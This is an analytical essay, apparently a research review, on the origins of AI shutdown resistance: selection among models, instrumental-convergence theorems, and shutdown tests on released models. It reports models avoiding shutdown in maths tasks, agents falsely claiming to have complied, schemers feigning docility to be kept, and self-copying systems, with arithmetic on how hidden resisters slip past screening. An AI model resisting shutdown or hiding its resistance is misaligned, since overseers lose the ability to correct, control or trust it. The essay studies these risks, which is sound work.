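When the prompt discouraged instrumental behaviour, the thinking models displayed it slightly more often than the instruct models. These percentages are all consistent with 71 test items, which would make the difference four answers for the smaller models and one for the larger ones. When the prompt encouraged the behaviour, the smaller thinking model displayed it more often than its instruct counterpart, but the larger one did so less often. The wording of the prompt made far more difference than the kind of training.

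The pretrained models responded less to the prompts. The difference between encouraging and discouraging prompts was about 42 percentage points for the smaller model and 35 for the larger, compared with 68 to 79 for the other versions. Training a model to follow instructions apparently makes it easier to suppress or bring out instrumental behaviour with a prompt.

Even a large difference between the thinking and instruct models would not have shown that reinforcement learning caused it, because the models also differ in their training examples and in how much they reason before answering. De la Fuente and Conmy cite a 2026 study by Josh Engels and colleagues, which found that many of the safety-related traits of Google's Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than from reinforcement learning. A developer who finds that a finished model resists shutdown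 should therefore test the versions saved after each stage before attributing the resistance to reinforcement learning.

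## Does choosing which models to keep act like natural selection?

A developer that saves a version of its model after each stage of training has to decide which version to build on, and later which model to release and when to retire it. If people kept models with a particular trait more often, these choices could spread that trait even if no stage of training rewarded it.

### The choices that act on whole models

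Natural selection requires variation, heredity, and differences in survival or reproduction that depend on inherited traits. Six kinds of choice about which models to keep come close to meeting these conditions.

| Choice | What varies | What later models inherit | What happens to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Weights saved at different points in training | All the chosen weights | Developers store or delete them |
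| Training recipe | Data, designs, settings and reward functions | The recipe, but no weights | Developers stop using them |
| Release | Finished candidates | Sometimes weights, and lessons from users' reactions | They stay inside the company or go back for more training |
| Retirement | Models in service | Nothing directly | They stop serving users, though the weights may stay in storage |
| User demand | Competing products | Features that developers copy from popular models | They lose users and income |
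| Reuse of outputs | Models that could supply training text | Habits that show in the text | Nobody trains on their outputs |

Variation and differences in which models last are easy to find in all six, but heredity is less certain. Further training from a checkpoint starts with all its weights, whereas a new pretraining run starts with random ones. A model from a new run would inherit its predecessor's resistance to shutdown only if that resistance came from something the two shared, such as the data or the reward function.

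Survival and reproduction also don't always go together. One model may serve customers for years without contributing to any successor, while another that is never released supplies training text for a whole family of later models. Similarly, a salmon dies after spawning but still leaves descendants. Staying in use past its retirement date spreads a model's traits only if the extra time gives it more influence on later models.

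Later models can inherit traits that nobody chose. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared models before and after they trained on tasks or data they had generated themselves, and safety declined in all of them. *Selection Is Not Learning* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studied similar loops, in which each round passes its updated weights to the next. Several existing loops pass on every update, so they have heredity but almost no selection. Most of the updates did not make correct answers more likely. The researchers added a check that tests the updated model on fresh questions and keeps the old one if the update has not helped. This cut the harmful share of accepted updates by 68% to 83% compared with accepting the same proportion of updates at random.

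### Users' protests over GPT-4o

User demand has already kept one model in service longer. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested because they preferred GPT-4o's warmer style or had come to think of it as a friend. Within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o again, reporting that only about one user in a thousand still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February.

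The first protest therefore kept the model available for about six more months. It may also have had a longer effect through heredity. OpenAI said that the feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so traits that users liked in GPT-4o could spread to later models even after GPT-4o was retired.

GPT-4o's manner made its continuation more likely, even though this didn't require the model to want anything. It therefore meets the broad definition of self-preservation in much the way a tumbling bacterium does. Because the resistance came from users, it was not shutdown resistance by the model.

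Demand and the developer's judgement can favour different models. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in trials with users, although some of the company's expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much.

### When copying the best performers changes what they learn

Selection between models can also bring out behaviour that ordinary training does not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with very small programs. In the simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so guessing 0 for each gives the smallest error. Guessing more than 0.5 for one particular number increases the error on that step, but makes the other number perfectly predictable on the next.

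Gradient descent did not learn this trick, because it adjusts each guess to reduce the present error. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many programs learn side by side. After each interval, an outer loop replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as learning speed. Although the formula for the error stayed the same, programs in large populations often learned to guess high.

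Any program that happened to guess high made its own next step easier. It was then more likely to be among the best performers when the outer loop compared scores, so the loop was more likely to copy the weights that had produced the high guess.

The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
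|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. Always defecting averages −0.5 per step, and always cooperating averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the programs learned only from the current reward. With ordinary training they defected, as intended. With population-based training, many learned to cooperate, even though cooperating benefited them only later. This happened more often when the population was larger and the outer loop copied programs more frequently.

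Part of the reason is that the outer loop compares programs after several steps, when the benefits of cooperating have begun to appear. But the effect also occurred when the loop compared programs after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program cooperating now was probably cooperating just before, so it is already receiving the benefit. This second mechanism doesn't require an outer loop. Q-learning without any copying between programs ended up cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

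The researchers tried to fix the problem by moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a program that made the next step easier helped whichever program arrived next and gained no advantage over it. This "context swapping" brought the unwanted behaviour close to its original level in both tests, though when there were ten programs and copying happened after every step, the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

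It did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news service. The simulated recommender system predicted which articles users would click, and its choices changed users' interests and how often they came back. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users faster. Once accuracy passed 60%, it changed users more than ordinary training did at the same level of accuracy. A recommender can become more accurate by learning what its users like or by ending up with users who are easier to predict, and the accuracy score can't be used to tell which happened.

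None of these programs could be shut down, and the researchers deliberately built in the opportunity to influence the future. Still, the results suggest that if a habit of delaying shutdown improved the scores developers use to compare finished models, their choices could spread the habit even though training never rewarded it. Developers could test for this. The effect should be weaker when they compare a few expensive models a few times, because in the experiments it grew with population size and copying frequency.

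### Would competition favour selfish AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will act as an outer loop on a much larger scale. This challenges Zador and LeCun's claim that AI systems never went through natural selection. In his view, Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold because AI systems vary, developers copy the successful ones, and some spread more than others. He adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour except in special circumstances, such as those of ants, and that these circumstances don't apply to AI development.

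He illustrates the argument with a story about companies that give AI agents more and more decisions because the agents are cheaper than people. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it tends to perform better and companies copy it. Some agents persuade their overseers that an off switch makes them less reliable. Others become hard to remove because power grids or people's personal lives depend on them, and some take on human traits that appeal to people's compassion. People's affection for GPT-4o resembles this last case, although it kept the model available for only a short time.

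This process depends more on the number of generations than on the time that passes. Hendrycks points out that software could pass through many generations in minutes if AI systems designed their own successors. He also thinks a few careful developers would not be enough, because less careful ones could build agents that outcompete theirs.

The fact that a model spreads more than others isn't enough to show that it is selfish. People copy a model because it is useful, and a model that refuses to be switched off is less useful for most purposes. But a business might well prefer an agent that keeps working through interruptions, and people who chose agents for persistence could get some that also ignore a request to stop. Whether this happens depends on what buyers notice and how much they care.

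### The comparison with domestic animals

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions do not specify who or what selects, so they cover dog breeding as well as life in the wild. The prediction of selfishness is based on life in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed.

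The reply relies on a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include:

- how faithfully offspring copy their parents
- whether a small change in an individual usually makes only a small difference to its success
- how far success depends on the individual's own features, as opposed to luck
- whether only specialised parts reproduce, as eggs and sperm do but skin cells don't.

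Boudry and Friederich think AI development is also far from the clearest Darwinian cases in other ways. Animals inherit mostly from their parents, but developers borrow ideas from rivals and from much older systems, so AI has no neat family tree. Engineers can also redesign a system in one large step. They consider the most important difference to be that people with some foresight choose both what to try and what to keep.

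They therefore compare AI models to domestic animals, whose breeding people control. Owners have killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, so many breeds became meek and obedient. Belyaev's foxes lost much of their fear of people in the same way. But domestic animals can still be dangerous, as dogs bred for fighting are, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Competition between companies doesn't necessarily undermine this control. Aviation became safer in a competitive market, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well. An AI system may also harm people who never bought it, whereas an airline's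 own passengers are on board when a plane crashes.

The comparison with breeding is a strong reply to the claim that selection makes selfish AI likely by default. It is less reassuring about what people will select for. Developers who choose the model with the best ratings may get one that flatters users. Breeders who relied on outward signs have also ended up with traits they didn't intend, including in potatoes that turned out to be poisonous.

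A model that was already selfish might pretend to be docile so that developers would keep it. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their objection is fair if natural selection is the only possible source of selfishness, but a model could also acquire a tendency to preserve itself from pretraining text or as a side effect of fine-tuning. That tendency would then persist unless selection removed it.

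### Systems that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich make an exception for AI systems that "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without people deciding which ones to copy. Like Hendrycks, they would expect such systems to evolve self-preservation and to resist being switched off if the systems varied and competed for computing power over many generations.

The remaining disagreement is about how close current methods are to natural selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think current methods are moving towards the second. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that the agents' success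 depends on coding tests that people chose. He contrasts it with Tierra, a simulation in which small programs compete for memory and processing time and have evolved parasites, though only inside a closed system.

Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeders would stay in control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their argument that farmers have bred animals and plants for traits that do not affect human control, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which may weaken that control. Boudry replies that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are a poor test, because they can only choose chess moves. The claim about animals is also too simple, since people bred dogs and tame foxes partly to be easier to control.

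They also object that nobody has overall control of models with public weights, which hobbyists, competitors and criminals can all modify. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who bred animals without a central plan, and who bred dogs for many different traits at once. Criminals might select AI for evading filters, but they would still be choosing it for their own purposes. This correctly describes who does the selecting, but it makes little difference to somebody trying to switch off such a system whether a criminal or blind selection made it evasive.

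In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that people can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which systems exploited weaknesses in a computer to make unauthorised copies. These experiments show that the first requirement for feral evolution, copying without human choice, is already within reach. The systems would also have to keep running outside the laboratory and pass on differences that affect how well they spread.

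If that happened, attempts to remove them could make the survivors harder to remove, just as antibiotics can leave behind resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, but expects a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable criteria that regulators could use to determine when a deployed system has become able to evolve. Neither side has supplied such criteria.

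Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* also quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on weights, designs and training procedures instead of "whole systems facing survival pressures". This is mostly true during training but less true afterwards, since OpenAI twice decided whether to keep running GPT-4o, a whole system.

### Being kept is different from avoiding shutdown

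Selection can also act on parts of a model. In 2025 Alex Mallen, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a "behavioural selection model" for predicting what AI systems will be motivated to do. In this account, selection acts on cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI system that influence its actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish when it sees some. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others, so a pattern should have more influence on the finished system if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

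To apply this, Mallen draws a diagram of causes. For a model that writes software, passing the tests leads to reward, and reward leads the training algorithm to strengthen whatever produced the passing code. Several motives would result in equally good scores:

- A reward-seeker passes the tests because it wants the reward.
- An influence-seeker passes them because it wants to be the system that people use.
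- A schemer has a distant goal, such as making paperclips, and needs people to deploy it before it can pursue that goal.
- A patchwork of narrower habits could also do well, without any single aim behind it.

The influence-seeker and the schemer both seek to be kept, the influence-seeker as a final goal and the schemer as a means to another goal. They seek to preserve their influence on what later copies do, so the end of any one running copy may not matter to them.

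Accepting shutdown can be the best way for a model to be selected for release. Suppose a company tells each candidate model during testing that it is about to be switched off, and releases only those that comply. If a candidate's goal is to be widely used, complying serves that goal, because the test ends one running copy while release creates millions more. Similarly, a honeybee that dies defending its hive helps spread the genes it shares with its relatives.

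Selection for compliance could favour both a model that accepts human control and one that complies only to be released. The two would behave alike until compliance stopped helping the second, for example when a company announced that it would permanently retire the model. Testers could not distinguish them by offering a future release in return for compliance.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a test that separates some of these motives. Developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful in a sealed environment. A reward-seeker that believes the offer accepts it, even though the developers will then retrain the model. An influence-seeker declines in order to stay in use. If developers train away the harmful behaviour, they may end up with an influence-seeker or a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers.

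This is a theoretical argument about idealised types, and Redwood Research expects real models to have mixed motives. Mallen also doesn't expect training to find the best-scoring motive. Many current models finish reinforcement learning without using cheats that would have raised their reward, because they never happened to try them. In his 2026 clarifications, he added that his model leaves out what an AI system might come to want by reflecting on its aims, which he thinks could be the main influence. The model also barely covers ideas that spread between running copies, for instance through a shared memory.

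### How much screening is enough?

Suppose models that resist retirement leave 1.1 successors for every one left by models that accept it, perhaps because developers delay replacing them and keep building on them. This figure is invented, since nobody has measured such an advantage. Without screening, the resisting models would spread as the cautious animals did, from 1% of models to half in about 48 rounds. That would take 12 years if each round were a new release every three months, but much less if each round were a checkpoint.

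Now suppose developers test every model and remove a fraction *s* of the resisters in each round, without removing any accepters:

growth per round in the ratio of resisters to accepters = 1.1 × (1 − *s*)

The ratio stops growing when *s* is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9.1%. If screening removes 10% of resisters, they slowly become rarer. If it removes half, they fall from 1% of models to less than 0.1% in four rounds. If screening also mistakenly removes 5% of accepters, it has to remove more than 13.6% of resisters to make them rarer.

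On these assumptions, even a poor test can keep resistance from spreading, which supports the comparison with domestication. But the calculation treats every resister as equally easy to catch. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 AI agents and found self-preservation in 26% of episodes. In 43% of those cases, the agent appeared to comply in conversation but never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken. A developer who read only the conversations, and not the logs of the agents' actions, would have missed these cases.

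To see the possible effect over time, suppose that 57% of resisters resist openly, 43% hide their resistance, and successors also resemble their predecessors in whether they hide it. Each round of screening removes 20% of the open resisters and none of the hidden ones. The first round therefore removes 11.4% of all resisters, which is above the threshold.

| Round | Open resisters per 990 accepters | Hidden resisters per 990 accepters | Resisters as a share of all models |
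|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 11.2 | 1.3% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 46.6 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 505 | 34% |

Resisters become slightly rarer for the first three rounds, then more common. By round ten, the developers see 72% fewer open resisters and could easily conclude that the screening has worked. But the screening has only removed models that resisted openly and left the others to multiply, without any model learning to hide its resistance. Even if the screening removed every open resister, the ratio of hidden resisters to accepters would still grow by a factor of 1.1 per round.

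Real models may not divide neatly into those that resist openly and those that resist covertly. Zhang and colleagues counted episodes, and the same agent might resist openly in one and covertly in another. If so, repeated testing would have a good chance of catching it. Developers also tend to retrain a model that fails a test instead of discarding it, and retraining could remove the resistance or only its visible signs.

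In this example, developers would stop the spread by also catching just over 9.1% of the hidden resisters per round. Comparing an agent's action log with what it said would catch resisters that falsely claim to have complied. Another approach doesn't require the model to resist. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the advice a model gives as the system facing replacement with the advice it gives as the proposed replacement, using the same performance figures.

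## Does a capable planner need a survival drive at all?

Natural selection, learning and copying can each give a system a habit of self-preservation before it meets any danger. A system that can plan might lack this habit and still work out, when someone is about to switch it off, that it should stop them.

### The argument that AI has no survival instinct

Zador and LeCun compared intelligence to an animal's horns in their article for Scientific American. Both can help an animal to survive or dominate others, but neither makes it want to. Their argument about survival has two premises and a conclusion:

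1. Survival instincts come from natural selection.
2. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
3. AI systems therefore have no survival instinct.

They supported the comparison with examples of intelligent animals that rarely dominate each other, such as orangutans, which live mostly alone. But orangutans still try to stay alive, so these examples are better evidence about dominance than about survival.

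The conclusion that AI systems lack survival instincts follows only if natural selection is the only source of such instincts, but a model might also pick up something similar from human writing. Even without a survival instinct, an AI system could preserve itself.

### Why a planner might want to stay on

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stay on because it can't keep playing if it is switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized this point in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. The agent therefore has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself.

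Agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. This reasoning doesn't require an evolutionary history, a pain signal or learned fear, so an agent with no survival instinct may still tend to survive.

The argument that a capable planner would value survival as a means to its goals does not show that an AI system will resist shutdown. The system can have a reason to stay on and a stronger reason to comply. Bostrom claimed only that agents would care about survival "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions.

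### The 2019 exchange

Zador and LeCun's article led to an argument on Facebook, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. The robot is certain to succeed if it presses the button and succeeds with probability 1 − *p* if it doesn't, where *p* is the chance of being switched off. Pressing the button is better however small *p* is, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a wish for power.

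The result assumes that pressing the button has no downside. If pressing it carried a 5% risk of failure, the robot would press it only when *p* was above 5%. Zador similarly objected that people might retaliate against a robot that killed someone. He added that a very powerful robot would have other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Zador's objection is a good reason to doubt that the robot would choose violence, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would resist shutdown.

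LeCun accepted the logic but thought it would matter only if designers were foolish. He wrote that the robot no longer has a reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. Designers could also put safeguards into its objective, just as carmakers fit brakes, and change the objective if problems appeared. He cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this example supported his side, because Facebook had given a powerful system the wrong objective.

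The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that the two sides differed partly in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting an AI system's values right, while Russell would not. Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), who doubts that genes can specify a fear of death, complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants should have debated how likely it is that an AI system's objective would make seeking power the best plan, or that the system would learn to seek power.

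LeCun also argued that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, because each carried out its task without regard to the objective used to train it. That argument is weaker now that agents can plan and complete long software tasks.

### How people preserve themselves by reasoning

People also protect themselves in ways that don't come from instinct. Bostrom points out that people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, though nobody would say they have a "drive" to do so.

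Giving up smoking is closer to self-preservation. Smoking can be pleasant, and the worst harm often comes decades later, so a smoker who waited to learn from lung cancer would learn too late. But a smoker can quit because they know the statistics and can imagine their own future. Similarly, a healthy person may buy medical insurance to pay for treatment they have never needed.

These examples don't fully separate reasoning from evolution, because most people who quit smoking also value staying alive for its own sake. But a parent who didn't, and who cared only about helping their children grow up, would still have a reason to quit.

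Life insurance provides for the buyer's family after the buyer dies, but it doesn't make the buyer any safer. Similarly, an AI agent that cared about the work but not about who did it could leave good notes for its replacement and accept shutdown.

LeCun argued in the 2019 exchange that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than built-in objectives do. Smokers who keep smoking despite knowing the risks seem to support him, but they are addicted to nicotine, and an AI planner need not have a craving that competes with its plan. It might still accept shutdown for other reasons, such as valuing obedience.

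### When the instrumental argument applies

Instrumental reasoning can lead an agent to resist shutdown only if the agent has a goal that concerns what happens in the world after the shutdown. The agent must also know that shutdown threatens the goal, have some way to prevent the shutdown, and have no stronger reason to comply. The table applies these conditions to three systems.

| Condition | Chess program | Coding agent halfway through a task | Agent with a ten-year aim |
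|---|---|---|---|
| A goal that outlasts the shutdown | No: it only ranks moves in a game | Yes, if it wants the code to work | Yes, for up to ten years |
| Awareness of the threat | No: its model of the game has no off switch | Only if it finds out, for example from a message | More likely, because a long plan has to allow for interruptions |
| A way to prevent shutdown | No: it can only choose moves | Sometimes, for example if it can edit the shutdown script | Depends on its access, but it has longer to find a way |
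| No stronger reason to comply | Does not arise | Depends on its instructions and training | Depends on how much it values obedience compared with its aim |

The table helps explain why people draw opposite lessons from chess. Boudry, writing for Human Progress, points out that no chess engine resists being unplugged just before it delivers checkmate. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that would kill to avoid being unplugged, because its goal gives no negative weight to murder. Both can be right, because an ordinary engine represents only the board, while the imagined robot also represents plugs and people and can act on them.

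The coding agent has a reason to resist only until it finishes its task. The 2019 exchange gives the example of an agent told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. That agent would never finish, so it would always have a reason to resist.

Even that agent might let its developers stop one running copy, since the other copies would pursue the same goal, but it might resist if the developers tried to retire every copy.

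### How many goals favour staying on?

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make "almost any goal" precise. They studied agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward that depends on the state. They assumed that each agent follows the best possible plan for its rewards. To compare goals, they considered every way of assigning a given set of rewards to the states.

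Suppose an agent can settle permanently in a shutdown state or in any of three rooms. These four places give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step, in some order, and only the long-run average counts. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the agent avoids it in the other 18, or 75%. With 99 rooms instead of three, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of cases.

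Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments where an agent can be shut down, avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the ways to assign any given set of rewards to the environment's states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this to at least three-quarters in a small example and extended the theory to agents that don't find the best plan. It suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

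Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, showed that these results depend on how researchers represent shutdown. He replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three rooms, the highest reward will be in Dreamland in nine cases out of 12, so most goals now favour giving up control. A sensible agent might see the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will choose.

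In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a more sceptical result about survival. Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia with desires drawn at random. On average, she wanted every outcome equally, and how much she wanted one was independent of how much she wanted the others. Gallow proved that in a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, so if she has to choose between shutdown and one fixed alternative, there is only a 50% chance that she stays on.

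Gallow found that Sia tends to favour acts that leave her more choices later, and in some decisions these may include acts that keep her alive. This helps explain the 75% in the three-room example. The agent usually avoids shutdown because staying on lets it choose any of the rooms afterwards, not because it likes being on.

He also distinguished what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, an agent might achieve more if it stayed on but still have good reason not to resist being shut down.

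### Survival as a wider choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defended a limited version of instrumental convergence. He assumed an agent that maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. The agent's goals are random, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values.

He argues that an agent that stays on could do nothing, which would produce the same results as being shut down, or it could do other things. Survival therefore gives it every option that shutdown does and more, so a random agent is more likely to choose survival, and in most cases is almost certain to.

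Tarsney acknowledges that this is an idealisation. Being idle may not have the same results as being off, for example if the agent uses expensive electricity or people react badly to its refusal to stop. Resistance can also fail. Suppose an agent values the likely result of shutdown at 0.5, the result of staying on at 0.8 and the result of a failed attempt to resist at 0.1. If resistance fails with probability *q*, the expected value of resisting is 0.8 − 0.7*q*, so resisting is better than shutdown only if *q* is below about 43%.

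Tarsney also proved that no general measure of power can predict every choice a random agent makes. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two kinds of power:

- The power to rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely.
- The power to raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one in six.

An agent that dislikes just one outcome prefers to rule it out, because that outcome would otherwise have a one-in-six chance of happening. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers a one-in-two chance of getting it to a one-in-three chance. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, nobody can say which power a random agent would choose. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal.

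### What the theorems establish about trained systems

These results show that self-preservation can be the best plan for many possible goals, even for an agent without a survival instinct. They do not give the probability that a particular trained model will resist shutdown, because developers do not choose goals at random.

Thorstad illustrates this with his own values. He regards helping an old woman across the street as slightly good and robbing her as terrible. Being able to swap these values on paper doesn't mean his upbringing could easily have produced the reverse. Likewise, acceptance of shutdown could be much more common among the goals that training produces than among all possible goals. It could also be less common, for example if training rewards models only for finishing their tasks.

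Turner and colleagues acknowledged much of this, cautioning that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to choose good reward functions. In a footnote to a revised version of their paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, they added that a reward function sometimes does not describe what a trained agent is trying to achieve. Tarsney likewise does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

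### Can designers give AI goals that end?

Boudry thinks the instrumental argument rests on wrongly attributing to machines the persistent goals of evolved animals. He argues that the goals people give AI should be "conditional and time-bounded", so that a system pursues them only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. This is a good objection to the claim that every intelligent system will resist shutdown. If an agent's goal doesn't depend on anything that happens after shutdown, the first condition in the table is not met.

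Whether a planner has a reason to keep running depends on its exact goal. A robot told to make as many cups of coffee as it can while it is running has such a reason, because it could make more by running for longer. A robot told to make each cup that someone orders, with no penalty for orders left unfilled after shutdown, does not. A deadline limits this incentive but doesn't remove it, because an agent with an hour to finish a job may have a reason to stay on for that hour.

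Boudry also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the agent's reward to zero. The rule gives the agent no reason to prefer compliance if shutdown also leaves it with zero, and developers would have to detect the resistance to enforce it.

Accepting further instructions means letting people change the goal, which Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to prevent. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this, arguing that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. If that is right, a perfectly rational planner could let its developers change its goal.

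A bigger difficulty is that designers may train an agent to pursue a different goal from the one they wrote down. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. In another experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to value the keys, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This resembles the maze agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors.

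A conditional goal could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the designers want a coding agent to finish its task unless someone tells it to stop, but nobody does so during training. An agent that wants to finish regardless would earn the same rewards.

Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will become catastrophic in advanced language models, because these models understand human instructions and moral ideas much better than the simple agents in the experiments. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused, saying this would cause unnecessary harm.

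This is some evidence that a language model can supply sensible limits that its instructions leave out, although an answer to a hypothetical question may not predict what an agent does with real tools. Thorstad is also arguing against a much larger failure, in which AI permanently takes power from humanity. A coding agent could delay its shutdown for an hour to finish a job without aiming to take power from humanity.

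## What do shutdown tests on language models reveal about the cause?

Researchers have tested dozens of released language models in situations where someone is about to shut them down or replace them. Resistance rates range from zero to more than 90%, sometimes for the same model under different instructions. This variation can help distinguish between possible causes of resistance because they predict different patterns.

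| Possible cause | Resistance should be higher when | Resistance should be lower when |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human writing | The scene resembles a story about a threatened person or machine | The request reads like routine maintenance, or the model has a calmer persona |
| A trained habit of finishing tasks, or reasoning about the current task | Work is unfinished | The work is done or cancelled, or instructions rank shutdown above it |
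| Survival as a final goal | The shutdown is permanent and threatens the model's own copy | The threat is mild, whether or not any work is left |
| Selection between models | Developers or users have kept resistant models | Developers have screened for compliance |

Trained habits and reasoning about the task share a row because shutdown tests have done little to separate them.

Trying to finish a task explains much of the resistance that models show when they are shut down partway through it, but not why some models do their assigned work badly to protect another model. No test has separated survival as a final goal from other explanations, partly because a threat of permanent shutdown also resembles a dramatic scene, which the model could be imitating.

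### Shutdown in the middle of a maths task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of trials.

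The researchers then changed the user's message to include a request to allow shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they specified that the request applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% when they ranked the request above "literally any other instruction".

A habit of finishing tasks would produce this pattern, because the models resisted less as the instructions gave the task a lower priority. But *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that most models resisted more when Palisade moved the instruction to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions that normally outrank anything the user types. This may be why Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, gives a resistance rate of about 90% for Grok 4 even with a strong instruction. None of the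 causes in the table predicts this effect of placement.

Another of Palisade's results fits a survival drive better. Chin reports that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. The shutdown would interrupt their maths task whether or not they ran again. But the message also makes the scene more like a story about a doomed machine, so imitation could explain the increase too.

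*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that Palisade's work was one study of one task, that the task involved no serious harm, and that the problem was largely limited to Grok 4. The last point holds only for trials in which Palisade asked the models to allow shutdown. Without that request, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

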